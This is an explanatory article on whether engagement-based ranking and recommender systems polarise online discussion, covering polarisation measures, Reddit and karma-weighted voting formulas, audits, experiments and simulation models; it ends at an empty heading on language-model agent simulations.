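# Do engagement-based ranking and recommender systems polarise online discussion?

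## What is being claimed, and how would one test it?

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by the votes, clicks, replies, shares and viewing time that they have already drawn or that software predicts they will draw. Large platforms such as Facebook, X and Reddit largely rank posts this way, and many smaller forums use votes alone. For about thirty years, critics have argued that software which helps people find what they like may also drive them apart. They accuse engagement-based ranking of strengthening opinions that already dominate, hiding opposing views, and making political groups more hostile to each other. Any one of these three claims could be true without the others.

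In a forum thread with two hundred comments about rent control, a reader may have time for only about fifteen. If the forum puts the comments with the highest net score (upvotes minus downvotes) at the top, other people's votes have in effect picked those fifteen. Seeing the votes may also affect how the reader judges the comments. LessWrong, a discussion forum devoted to careful reasoning, shows a comment's author, then how much others liked the comment, then how much they agreed with it, all before the text. *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* argues that this order makes it harder for readers to form their own opinions.

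Two neighbours who open Facebook at the same moment see different posts because a recommender system, software that selects and orders items for each user, has personalised their feeds. It often includes items from accounts they do not follow. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), it chooses largely by predicted views, clicks and watch time. If one neighbour has spent time watching videos of shouting matches at council meetings, the system will probably show them more. The usual comparison is with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without using predictions.

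### Four meanings of polarisation

Ideological polarisation means that opinions on issues move further apart. Comparing the average Democrat with the average Republican can mislead, because the gap widens if conservative Democrats switch parties, even if nobody has changed their mind on any issue. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* by ignoring party labels. They used an algorithm to divide survey respondents into two clusters by their answers on 14 issues, then measured how far apart the clusters were, how much people disagreed within each cluster, and how equal the clusters were in size.

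The size measure equals 1 when the clusters split the population evenly and falls to about 0.47 when they split it 90 to 10, because a society with one large camp and a few dissenters mostly agrees. By that standard, a forum whose votes drive out its minority becomes less polarised. Majority amplification, where the majority view gets a larger share of visibility than its share of supporters, therefore differs from polarisation. The two can move in opposite directions, as when each forum grows more uniform while the forums drift further apart.

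Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political side, usually measured against liking for one's own. Perceived polarisation is how far apart people believe the sides to be. Young and colleagues note that people consistently overestimate this distance. People also misjudge who their opponents are. Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, recounts a survey in which Democrats guessed that 44 per cent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when the true figure was 2 per cent.

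Group polarisation occurs when the members of a group discuss an issue and afterwards hold a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. On a scale from −5 to 5, a group that averaged 2 before the discussion might average 3 after it. This can happen with no opponents present. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this sense of the term familiar outside psychology, and in *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000) he treats the effect as a statistical regularity of deliberating groups. It produces ideological polarisation only if groups on both sides become more extreme.

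One of these kinds of polarisation can rise while another stays the same. For example, ten members of a hypothetical forum disagree about rent control, with five placing themselves at 3 on a seven-point scale and five at 5. A year later all ten give the same answers as before, but their warmth towards the other five has dropped from 50 degrees to 30 on a hundred-degree scale. Affective polarisation has risen, while ideological polarisation has not changed. If the members at 3 now also imagine that their opponents are at 7, perceived polarisation has risen too.

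In the United States, people came to like the opposing party less for twenty years without moving much further apart on the issues. By Young and colleagues' measure, which uses the American National Election Studies, the distance between the two opinion clusters stayed roughly flat from 1988 to 2008, then grew until 2020. Fiorina shows that people's ratings of the opposing party in the same survey had been falling steadily since the late 1980s. But Fiorina doubts that dislike can be separated cleanly from disagreement on the issues, since people who see the parties diverging have an ordinary reason to like the other one less.

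### Where the worry came from

The idea is older than social media. *Electronic Communities* (Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1997) attributes "cyberbalkanization" to limited attention rather than ranking software. A person can keep up with only so many contacts. Those contacts used to be whoever lived nearby, including people in different occupations. Once a network puts everyone within reach, people who prefer others like themselves can choose only such contacts.

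One worked example has twelve agents of three types. When they move from local to global access, the average similarity of what two agents know falls from 0.77 to 0.27, where 1 would mean identical knowledge. An index of separation between communities rises from 0.35 to its maximum of 1, meaning that no community shares a member with any other. The result depends entirely on the preference built into the model. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson wrote, "We do not argue that increased balkanization must result from increased connectivity", and they found that the same technology would bring people together if they had a taste for variety.

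Sunstein's book *Republic.com* (2001) added an account of what happens to opinions inside the enclaves. Sunstein argues that like-minded people who talk mainly to one another become more extreme, and that this is a danger even if only some people, not most, wall themselves off. In the excerpt published as *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, he also holds that mere exposure to the views of others has this effect, even without discussion. The argument depends heavily on that second claim when applied to feeds, where many people read and never reply.

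A reply in Boston Review disputed the factual premise. In March 2001 the three most popular sites, Yahoo, AOL and MSN, each reached more than 45 per cent of the internet audience with much the same general news, and the typical user was online for about ten hours a month, which left plenty of time to encounter disagreement elsewhere. This was a good objection in 2001, but it does not automatically apply to feeds that people check all day.

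By 2007 the emphasis had begun to shift from filtering done mostly by readers to filtering done by companies. In *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*, Sunstein observed that people no longer needed to design a personal newspaper, because companies could assemble one from what similar people had liked. The activist Eli Pariser gave this version its lasting name, the "filter bubble". In an interview with The Marginalian (2011), Pariser defined it as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", built by the filters of Facebook, Google and Yahoo News and filled with whatever most compels a person to click.

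A more recent worry is that ranking posts by clicks and other reactions promotes hostility. Hostile posts about political opponents tend to draw more reactions, according to earlier research that Stray and colleagues cite, so a ranker that rewards reactions may favour them. A reader of such a feed would constantly hear about political opponents, mostly in negative terms, whereas a reader in a filter bubble would rarely encounter the other side. Evidence that bubbles are rare would therefore count against Pariser's account but not against the worry about hostility.

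### From ranking to posting

Spelled out in full, the claim has four links:

- **Ranking:** certain posts, such as popular or hostile ones, rise above others.
- **Exposure:** people actually see more of those posts.
- **Attitudes:** seeing them changes what people think about issues or feel about opponents.
- **Posting:** people then write and vote differently, which gives the ranking software new reactions to work from.

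A post's ranking does not fully determine its exposure. People may never open the page where a post is ranked first, and they also see posts through searches, direct links and other apps. Stray and colleagues, for example, used a browser extension to reorder participants' feeds on desktop computers, but participants still saw the platforms' own feeds on their phones.

What people post can also change without any change in their attitudes. Someone whose political views stay the same may still learn that insults get votes, or that unpopular comments are ranked low and get no replies, and write accordingly. A forum can therefore lose its dissenters even if none of them has changed their mind.

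No single kind of study covers the whole chain.

| Kind of study | What the researcher does | What it can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Records what a platform ranks high, using test accounts or real users' feeds, and compares it with another order | Ranking; also exposure, if the feeds belong to real users | Does not by itself measure a change in attitudes |
| Observational study | Compares people, places or periods as they are | Associations between exposure, attitudes and posting | People with strong views may choose different feeds in the first place |
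| Randomised experiment | Assigns users by lot to different feeds and compares them afterwards | Whether a change of ranking causes changes in exposure, attitudes or posting | Usually changes the feeds of a few users while everyone else's stay the same |
| Simulation | Programs artificial users and a ranking rule, then runs them together | Whether the whole loop could produce polarisation | The result depends on how the programmer assumes people behave |

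The American trend shows why observation alone settles little. Issue polarisation began rising sharply in 2008, which fits social media as a cause but also fits other explanations. The University of Cambridge's *Political division in the US surged from 2008 onwards* mentions both the financial crisis and the launch of Apple's App Store that year. Young and colleagues found no clear evidence of a worldwide rise across 76 countries with repeated surveys between 1999 and 2022. This is mild evidence against any theory that feeds are enough on their own to increase polarisation, although it covers only opinions on issues and not hostility.

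Experiments, by contrast, establish causes, but sometimes in rather artificial situations. Sunstein reports that in 2005 about sixty people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed politics for fifteen minutes in like-minded groups, and most held more extreme views afterwards. This is evidence about how such discussions affect attitudes, but because the researchers formed the groups themselves, it offers no evidence that any platform brings like-minded people together.

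### Degrees, standard deviations and null results

Most of what researchers know about political hostility in America comes from the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate each party, or its supporters, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The usual measure of affective polarisation is a person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the other. According to figures compiled at the University of Arizona, the average own-party rating barely changed between 1978 (70.7 degrees) and 2024 (70.1), while the average rating of the other party fell from 48.0 to 20.6. The gap therefore grew from about 23 degrees to about 50, or a little under 0.6 of a degree a year. The share of partisans who gave the other party a zero rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 21 per cent in 2016, according to Iyengar (2024), in *Fear and Loathing in American Politics*.

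Many papers report effects in standard deviations instead of degrees. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. In a 2024 survey of Americans reported in *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?* (Bankert and Zingher, 2026), partisans gave the other party's supporters an average of 24 degrees, with a standard deviation of 22. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations on that question is therefore about 2 degrees, or between three and four years of the long-term decline. This conversion does not work for an index that averages several questions. For instance, Stray and colleagues report a fall of 0.027 standard deviations on their index of affective polarisation, which seems negligible, but a more noticeable fall of 1.5 degrees in the thermometer gap from the same experiment.

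The thermometer may not measure hatred. Bankert and Zingher also asked people to judge their opponents' character and to say how willing they were to mix with them socially. Thermometer ratings correlated fairly strongly with judgements of character (0.62) but only weakly with social distance (below 0.30), so many people who rate the other side coldly would still work with them. Fiorina suspects that many answers express team loyalty, and cites a survey of north-eastern states in which 17 to 20 per cent of baseball fans objected to a child marrying a fan of a rival club. In the same survey, 19 per cent objected to a Democrat in the family and 32 per cent to a Republican. This criticism weakens claims about how much Americans hate each other more than it weakens experiments. If two randomly assigned groups answer differently after months with different feeds, the feeds have changed something,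 even if it is partly the urge to express loyalty.

Finally, a null result means that a study could not distinguish the effect from zero. Larger studies can rule out smaller effects. With a standard deviation of 22 degrees, a simple comparison of two groups of 200 people has a margin of error of about 4.3 degrees either way, so it could easily miss an effect as large as seven years of the national decline. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin falls to about 1.4 degrees.

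A large study can find no effect because its change to the ranking barely altered what people saw. Suppose that ten more hostile posts in every hundred lower readers' feelings towards the other party by 2 degrees. A new ranking that removes only three in every hundred would raise them by 0.6 of a degree, and the experiment with 2,000 people per group would most likely report no effect, even though hostile posts were doing harm. That result also wouldn't rule out other harms from the ranking, which might still be burying minority comments or encouraging people to write angrier ones. Similarly, an audit showing that hostile posts rise to the top doesn't show that anyone's feelings changed.

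Stray and colleagues expect that changing the ranking across a whole platform would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, partly because the people who write posts would adapt to the change. An experiment that reorders the feeds of a few thousand scattered readers gives those writers almost no reason to adapt.

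## How do upvotes and karma decide what forum readers see?

Forums are the easiest place to see how ranking works, because several have published their formulas. The simplest rule is to sort by upvotes minus downvotes. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* describes this as the default on that site, a question-and-answer forum for programmers. An answer with 12 upvotes and 2 downvotes scores 10, so it appears above one with 9 upvotes and no downvotes.

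A net score depends on how many people voted as well as how many approved. Single Lunch's *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) gives the example of a comment with 4,500 upvotes and 4,000 downvotes. Although nearly half its voters disliked it, it scores 500 and ranks above a comment with 400 upvotes and no downvotes. Net score also favours comments posted early, because readers see them first and they have longer to collect votes. Sorting by the percentage of votes that are upvotes would solve the first problem, but a comment with a single upvote and no downvotes would then score 100 per cent and go to the top.

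### Reddit's "hot" formula

Reddit consists of many separate communities, each with its own topic. Its historical formula for ranking posts, called "hot", combines a post's net score with its age. Blender, an open-source graphics project, published code adapted from Reddit's, with this formula at its core:

hot = sign(s) × log₁₀|s| + t / 45,000

Here s is the net score, and t is the number of seconds between a fixed moment in December 2005 and the time of posting. The logarithm turns a score of 10 into 1, 100 into 2 and 1,000 into 3. The sign makes that number negative if downvotes outnumber upvotes, and a net score of zero counts as 0. The formula divides t by 45,000, the number of seconds in 12.5 hours, so a post needs ten times the score to stay level with one posted 12.5 hours later. MIT Open Learning, which built a discussion site on Reddit's code, also notes this. Newer posts push older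 ones down the page because they start with higher hot values, not because the older posts' values fall over time.

Because of the logarithm, early votes matter far more than late ones. Raising a post's score from 1 to 2 helps it as much as posting it 3 hours and 46 minutes later, while raising it from 100 to 101 helps as much as posting it about 3 minutes later. The first few people to vote on a new post therefore have a lot of power over who else sees it, even if nobody's vote influences anyone else's.

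*Deriving the Reddit Formula* (Miller, 2015) works out how a site should rank posts if readers gain from each new post they like, lose from each new post they dislike, and get nothing from posts they have already seen. Assuming that people reload the page every 5.43 hours on average, the resulting formula is almost identical to Reddit's, but it also divides the net score by roughly the total number of votes. Because Reddit's formula lacks this step, a divisive post with 1,000 upvotes and 900 downvotes ranks level with an equally old post that has 100 upvotes and no downvotes.

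### "Best", or how to trust a small number of votes

For comments, Reddit introduced a different rule in 2009, called "best". It treats the votes so far as a poll of everyone who might eventually vote. A small poll leaves more doubt than a large one, so the rule ranks each comment by a cautious estimate of its upvote share. This estimate is the lower end of the Wilson confidence interval, named after Edwin B. Wilson, who worked out the mathematics in 1927:

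lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√((p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the share of votes that are upvotes, n is the number of votes, and z sets how cautious the estimate is. For a 95 per cent interval, z is 1.96, and a comment with one upvote and no downvotes scores only 0.21. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote scores 0.62, so it ranks above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, which scores 0.54.

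The cartoonist Randall Munroe used that last pair to explain the rule, in a passage that Stack Overflow quotes. He argued that mistakes would correct themselves, because a comment placed too high quickly gets more votes, which bring it down if people dislike it. The choice of z affects new comments most. Blender's code sets z to 1, which would raise the score of a comment with a single upvote from 0.21 to 0.50 in the formula above.

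According to Stack Overflow's post, the rule would probably be less useful there. Questions rarely got more than 30 answers, and readers might be confused to see a low-scoring answer above a high-scoring one. Stack Overflow users also lost some reputation when they downvoted, so downvotes were probably rarer than on Reddit, where there was no such penalty.

### Sixty voters against forty

Suppose 100 people read two posts, one arguing for view A and the other for view B. Sixty readers hold view A and forty hold view B. Everyone upvotes the post they agree with and downvotes the other.

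| Rule | Post for A | Post for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | +20 | −20 | A ranks first |
| "Best" (95 per cent interval) | 0.50 | 0.31 | A ranks first |
| "Hot", before adding the time term | +1.30 | −1.30 | B draws level only if it is about 32.5 hours newer |

If 60 per cent of voters hold view A and 40 per cent hold view B, and they all vote by view on six A comments and four B comments, then sorting by net score or "best" puts the six A comments first. A reader who stops there sees nothing from a view that 40 per cent of voters hold. This is majority amplification, and it happens even though none of the formulas uses the content of a post.

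Under "hot", the gap widens in a bigger forum. If 1,000 people split in the same proportions, the scores become +200 and −200, and the B post must be 57.5 hours newer to rank equally. Under "best", the two bounds become 0.57 and 0.37, and with more votes they would approach 0.6 and 0.4. So "best" helps a good comment that arrived late, but not one that most voters downvote, however many people see it.

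Most of the gap in this example comes from downvotes. If people only upvoted, the posts would score 60 and 40. Under "hot", B would need to be just 2.2 hours newer, and under "best" the bounds would be 0.94 and 0.91. A site that discourages downvoting may therefore bury fewer minority views, even if it ranks by net score.

Scores also depend on turnout. If only 30 of the 60 A supporters vote but all 40 B supporters do, the B post scores +10 and the A post −10. These rules therefore amplify the majority among voters, which may not be the majority among readers. Voting strictly by side is an extreme case, since many real readers will upvote a good argument for a view they reject.

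### When some votes count for more

On some forums, one person's vote is worth more than another's. Karma is the running total of votes that a member has received, and LessWrong uses it to set the strength of the member's own votes. The EA Forum, where people discuss effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, does the same. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote takes one click and is worth 1 point, or 2 points from members with at least 1,000 karma. Clicking and holding casts a strong vote, which is worth up to 16 points. EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the same scale:

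| Karma needed | Points per strong vote | Karma needed | Points per strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

The highest levels may be empty in practice. In the comments on *eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, a post on the EA Forum, one member reported having a strong vote of 8 points, and another said that nobody there had 25,000 karma. But even 8 points equals eight newcomers' votes, and three members with strong votes of 7, 8 and 9 points can cancel the votes of 24 newcomers.

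Now suppose ten of the sixty A supporters have at least 1,000 karma and cast strong votes of 6 points, while everyone else casts votes of 1 point. The A post gets 50 points from ordinary supporters, 60 from the ten strong voters and 40 against, so it scores +70. The B post scores −70. The gap has grown from 40 points to 140, although nobody has changed their mind. If a forum fed these scores into the "hot" formula, the B post would have to be 46 hours newer to rank equally, up from 32.5 hours.

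The same rule can also work against the majority. If the strong voters supported B, four of them would tie the vote and five would put B ahead. In general, though, the majority can earn karma more easily. In the original vote, the author of the A post gains 20 karma and the author of the B post loses 20. After fifty such posts each, the A author would have gained 1,000 karma, enough for a 6-point vote, and the B author would have lost 1,000.

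*revisiting the karma system*, another EA Forum post, argues that members with the most karma tend to be the most active and are probably the most committed to the movement's usual beliefs, so giving them stronger votes would multiply any existing groupthink. This is plausible, but the post reasons from incentives and doesn't measure what happened on the forum. Weighting votes by karma also makes it hard for a crowd of new accounts to take over the ranking. Because LessWrong has a separate vote for agreement, members who use both votes as intended would not vote strictly by side as in the example.

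### What Reddit uses now

According to a company announcement quoted by Social Media Today, Reddit's new "Best" sort for the mobile home feed uses machine learning to predict which posts each person will enjoy, based on their upvotes, downvotes, subscriptions, posts and comments. A vote therefore counts towards a post's public score and also gives the company information about the voter's taste. The new sort has little in common with the comment rule of the same name, and "Hot" and the Wilson formula no longer explain what people see when they open Reddit.

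Reddit has since moved further in this direction. On an earnings call, Reddit (2026) said that it was using AI and machine learning to make the app feel more personalised. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book* that Reddit began splitting the home feed in two in October 2026. The "For You" feed mixes posts from communities the user has joined with recommendations from elsewhere, while "Following" leaves the recommendations out. Changelogs reproduced in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* describe "For You" as an adaptation of the existing home feed. "Following" is not necessarily chronological, as Reddit was still testing sorting options in October.

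Reddit has also been retiring its best-known shared ranking, r/popular, which shows everyone the same list of posts that are doing well across the site. For years it served as a front page for people without an account. The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* (2025) reports that the chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the feed "sucks" and mainly highlights what the most active users like. The second complaint is the turnout problem from the example above, but across a whole platform. According to heise's *More personalization*, Reddit planned to hide r/popular from new users and from those who rarely open it.

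### An audit of r/popular

Because r/popular showed posts in the same order to everyone, researchers could study its ranking without creating fake accounts. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2026), Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular every two minutes for 11 months, from March 2022 to February 2023. They analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts from 694 communities. On average, a post stayed in the top 100 for about six hours.

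Recent votes and total comments best predicted whether a post stayed near the top. A post with twice as many votes as another in the previous ten minutes had 161 per cent higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. A post with twice as many total comments had 92 per cent higher odds of staying there. Posts with twice as many recent votes also had 15 per cent higher odds of moving up the list, and those with twice as many recent comments had 7 per cent higher odds.

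By contrast, raising the share of upvotes by a twentieth changed the odds of staying near the top by less than 5 per cent in either direction. This fits Miller's complaint that "hot" ignores that share. Oddly, posts with higher net scores were less likely to stay, other things being equal. Chan and colleagues suspect that their model left out something related to score, so this result does not show that Reddit penalised popular posts. Their model of upward and downward moves explained very little of the variation, so factors they couldn't observe may account for much of it.

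To better estimate the effect of comments, they compared posts that were similar in age, rank, title and earlier comments but had just received different numbers of new comments. Getting more than 11 comments in ten minutes raised the odds of moving up by about 11 per cent and lowered the odds of moving down by about 12 per cent. A downvote lowers a post's score, but a reply saying that the post is wrong still counts as a comment. If the sixty A supporters argue with the B post instead of ignoring it, they may therefore help to keep it visible.

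Chan and colleagues examined whether r/popular favoured posts with nasty comments. They counted a comment as undesired if software classified it as toxic or if someone, presumably a moderator or bot, had removed it. A higher share of undesired comments had no significant effect on whether a post moved up or down. The one exception was in the top ten, where a post's odds of staying were 13 per cent higher when at least 31 per cent of recent comments were undesired than when the share was below about 19 per cent.

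Moving up the ranking by at least one place increased a post's rate of new comments by 8 per cent over the next two minutes, and moving up by at least five places increased it by 10 per cent. Commenting declined gradually down the list until about rank 80, then fell sharply. The same upward moves increased undesired comments by 9 and 11 per cent, so their share of the discussion stayed about the same. A thread's own history was a much better guide to its quality, as posts with twice the share of undesired comments went on to receive 84 per cent more of them.

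Comments thus help a post to climb, and climbing brings it more comments, so a small early lead can grow. Chan and colleagues observed the feed without changing it, so their audit can't show how much of a post's success comes from this loop. A breaking news story, for instance, may attract comments and rise for reasons that matching does not account for. The researchers also did not record whether the posts that rose expressed majority or minority opinions.

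## Why might ranking by popularity push opinions apart?

Popularity ranking creates a loop, because votes decide which posts people see, and people vote only on posts they see. Suppose a forum allows only upvotes and shows two posts, one for view A and one for view B. Of every 100 readers, 60 hold view A and 40 hold view B, and they upvote any post they see that supports their view. Eighty per cent of readers see the top post, and 20 per cent see the one below it.

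If the A post is on top, it gets 48 votes (80 per cent of 60), while the B post gets 8 (20 per cent of 40). A 60/40 split of opinion becomes an 86/14 split in votes. If the forum showed the posts in random order, half the readers would see each one, and the votes would be 30 and 20, matching the 60/40 split of opinion. After another 100 readers, the ranked posts have 96 and 16 votes. The split is still 86/14, but A's lead has doubled from 40 votes to 80, so it would take more late B voters to reverse the order.

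The loop can also favour the minority. If the B post starts on top, perhaps because someone wrote it earlier, it gets 32 votes to A's 12 and stays there. The A post can overtake it only if enough readers look further down. If 55 per cent saw the top slot and 45 per cent the second, the B post would get 22 votes and the A post 27. In this example, the view that gets ahead first keeps its lead whenever the top slot draws more than 60 per cent of readers.

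Real loops may be much weaker. In Chan and colleagues' audit of r/popular, climbing the list brought a post only slightly more new comments.

### From one uniform forum to two opposed camps

Amplifying the majority's opinion makes a single forum look more uniform. It splits people into two camps only if something else also happens, such as dissenters leaving, people gathering in separate forums, or software ranking posts differently for each group.

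Suppose a second forum has 100 people, of whom 60 hold view B and 40 hold view A. Twenty B supporters, tired of seeing their posts buried, leave the first forum for the second, and 20 A supporters move the other way. Both forums are now split 80/20. Under the same upvote rule, a majority post in the top slot gets 64 votes and the minority post gets 4, a 94/6 split. Across the two forums, each view still has 100 supporters and nobody has changed their mind, but most people now read little from the other side.

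Personalised ranking can have a similar effect without anyone leaving. If the original forum counted only A supporters' votes when ranking posts for A supporters, and did the same for B, each group would see its own post first. This would end the majority amplification for the 40 B supporters, who saw the A post above their own in the shared ranking, but the two groups would also read different things. A change that helps members of a minority see each other's posts can therefore separate the camps further.

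None of this makes anyone's opinions more extreme. For that, people must respond to what they read.

### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Sunstein discusses two main explanations for group polarisation. The first is that a group has a limited pool of arguments. If most of a group favours rent control, its members will together know many arguments for it and few against it, so most of the arguments new to each member will support the group's existing view. Ranking by votes could make the pool even more one-sided by filling the top of a thread with the majority's comments.

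The second explanation is that people shift their opinions to protect their reputation and self-image. Someone who thinks of themselves as a firm defender of tenants may discover that half the group is firmer, and shift their position to keep up. Simple conformity would instead pull everyone towards the group's average. A forum that displays scores makes it easy to see which positions its members admire.

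Both explanations have experimental support. Learning other people's positions without any discussion shifted attitudes to risk about half as much as discussion did. Sunstein points out that this doesn't settle which explanation is right, because other people's positions may also be evidence about the correct answer.

A group that leans one way overall can become more extreme even if it contains dissenters. In a study of punitive damages with 3,000 people in 500 groups, the size of the shift depended on the group's median starting view, not on how widely its members disagreed. By contrast, groups of six split evenly between two opposed sides moved towards the middle. They moved least on prominent public questions such as capital punishment, where people had probably already heard most of the arguments. For the same reason, one-sided discussion may change minds less on old political disputes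 than on new ones.

The effect is stronger when members leave because they dislike the group's direction, since those who remain have fewer people to moderate their views. Two groups that start only slightly apart in their opinions can then end up far apart, provided that the members of each talk mainly to one another.

People's posts may become more alike before their opinions do. Sunstein describes an experiment in which people went along with a wrong answer in public more often when they thought the others belonged to their own group. When they answered anonymously afterwards, group membership made little difference.

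### When a share counts for more than a click

Popularity ranking might also favour extreme material because the people who react most are not typical readers. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, people on a platform want to know something uncertain, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with an estimate, and each news item contains one. Both sets of estimates form bell curves around the truth, so moderate people and moderate news items are the most common.

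People can tell which side an item is on before opening it, but must click to find out how extreme it is. Most prefer items from their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top. After reading, some people like or share the item if it is close to their own estimate. The crucial assumption is that people with more extreme views do this more often. In the simplest version, the probability that someone is willing to like or share is:

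p = 1 − e^(−d²/2)

Here d is the distance, in standard deviations, between the person's estimate and the dividing line between the two sides. The probability is zero for someone on the line, 39 per cent at one standard deviation and 86 per cent at two.

The platform then ranks items by popularity:

popularity = clicks + η × (likes and shares)

η (eta) is the extra weight the platform gives to a like or share. Suppose 100 people open a moderate article and 10 share it, while another 100 open an extreme article and 40 share it. If η is 0, both articles have a popularity of 100. If η is 10, the moderate article has 200 and the extreme one has 500. The extreme article then moves up the ranking and draws more clicks, including from people who would never share it.

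When Germano and colleagues raised η from 0 to 100 in simulations, polarisation, measured as the distance between the average item clicked by people on the left and the average item clicked by people on the right, rose from 1.8 to 2.8. The average distance of clicked items from the truth also rose, from 2.4 to 3.6.

The result reverses if everyone is equally likely to like and share. Moderates then give most of the likes because there are more of them, and raising η to 100 lowers polarisation from 1.8 to 1.3. So in the model, popularity ranking divides people when the most active users are also the most extreme, which Germano and colleagues argue is typical of political news but not of entertainment or sport.

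Personalisation increases polarisation in both versions. In the model, the platform can discount clicks and shares from the other side when it ranks items for each group, and the more it does so, the less the two groups read in common. The model covers what people click but not what they come to believe, so it can explain polarised opinions only if people's beliefs move towards what they read.

### Testing the loop on people

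*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this model on Americans. The team, which includes Germano and Gómez, first showed 432 people randomly ordered lists of ten articles about gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Each list covered a single event and had two articles from each of five political positions. Participants opened one article from each list and then reported whether they would like or share it on social media.

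The assumptions held, but more weakly than in the original model. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9 per cent more likely. People chose articles matching their own position roughly one and a half to two times as often as chance would predict. About half of those at either extreme said they would like or share the article, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of moderates and centrists. This difference is far smaller than in the original model, which gives people at the dividing line a zero probability of liking or sharing.

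In a second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed as earlier participants clicked. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same ranking. The other ranked articles separately for left, centre and right, and gave each like or share an extra weight of 100. This table shows the average position of each kind of article, where 1 is the top:

| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
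|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalised, shown to the left | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, shown to the centre | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised, shown to the right | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Centrist articles rose to the top of the shared ranking, even though most participants in the first experiment placed themselves towards the ends of the political scale. This was probably because all three groups clicked on them. Ranking by popularity alone can therefore favour articles with broad appeal when the audience is mixed.

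Under the personalised ranking, people on the left and right clicked about 20 per cent more on extreme articles from their own side, and about 15 to 20 per cent less on centrist ones. Centrists' clicks didn't change significantly. The results varied by topic. Polarisation didn't rise for gender policies, and extremism didn't rise significantly for climate change.

D'Ignazi and colleagues changed personalisation and the weight on likes and shares at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Their simulations suggest that personalisation had the larger effect on polarisation. They also ran only three separate lists for each topic and ranking, too few for a statistical test that treats each list as one result. Grouping the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50 gave the same pattern of significant results as counting every click separately. The experiment doesn't show whether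 participants' opinions changed.

Germano and colleagues compared surveys of political opinion from before and after January 2018, when Facebook began giving shares and reactions more weight relative to clicks. In Italy, the share of people placing themselves outside the political centre rose by about 5 percentage points more among those who used the internet to form political opinions than among others. In the United States, the share calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by about 7 points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media.

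These results fit the model but are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. The Italian survey had no question about Facebook, and the American one included questions about social media use only at irregular intervals, which makes it hard to check whether the groups were already drifting apart. Facebook's update also increased personalisation. Affective polarisation rose in Italy too, by about 0.12 standard deviations according to the paper's table, although its text gives 0.9.

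### Polarisation without echo chambers

Törnberg (2022), in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting*, proposes that digital media polarise people by bringing them into contact with others far beyond their own area, rather than by isolating them. In this account, the wider contact lines up many separate disagreements along party lines.

Imagine two towns, each with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Nearly everyone in the first town supports building railways, and nearly everyone in the second opposes it. People talk mainly to their neighbours, so opinions on railways differ by town rather than by party. A Republican and a Democrat from the same town disagree about taxes but agree about railways.

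Now they all go online and seek out people like themselves. Republicans from both towns influence one another and come to oppose railways, while Democrats from both towns come to support them. Half the population still supports railways, and every conversation has made two people more alike, but people now disagree along party lines. If the same thing happens with diet, music and hunting, members of opposing parties have less and less in common. In *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think*, a press release reprinted by India Education Diary, Törnberg gives a similar example of how local ties restrain partisanship, saying that Republicans in Mississippi may resemble nearby Democrats more than they resemble Republicans in Texas.

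*The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics* (2025) describes Törnberg's simulation as an extension of a model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which people copy traits from one another. Törnberg lets simulated people interact over long distances as well as with neighbours, and makes them more likely to interact with others who resemble them. As in Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's much older example, access to more people leads to division because people prefer others like themselves.

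This mechanism doesn't need engagement-based ranking, since a chronological feed full of distant allies could have the same effect. But a recommender system might speed it up by introducing people to allies they would not have found themselves. Sunstein's argument suggests that more contact beyond one's own circle should help, but Törnberg's suggests that this depends on whether the contact creates ties across party lines or replaces them.

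### Simulations with language-model agents

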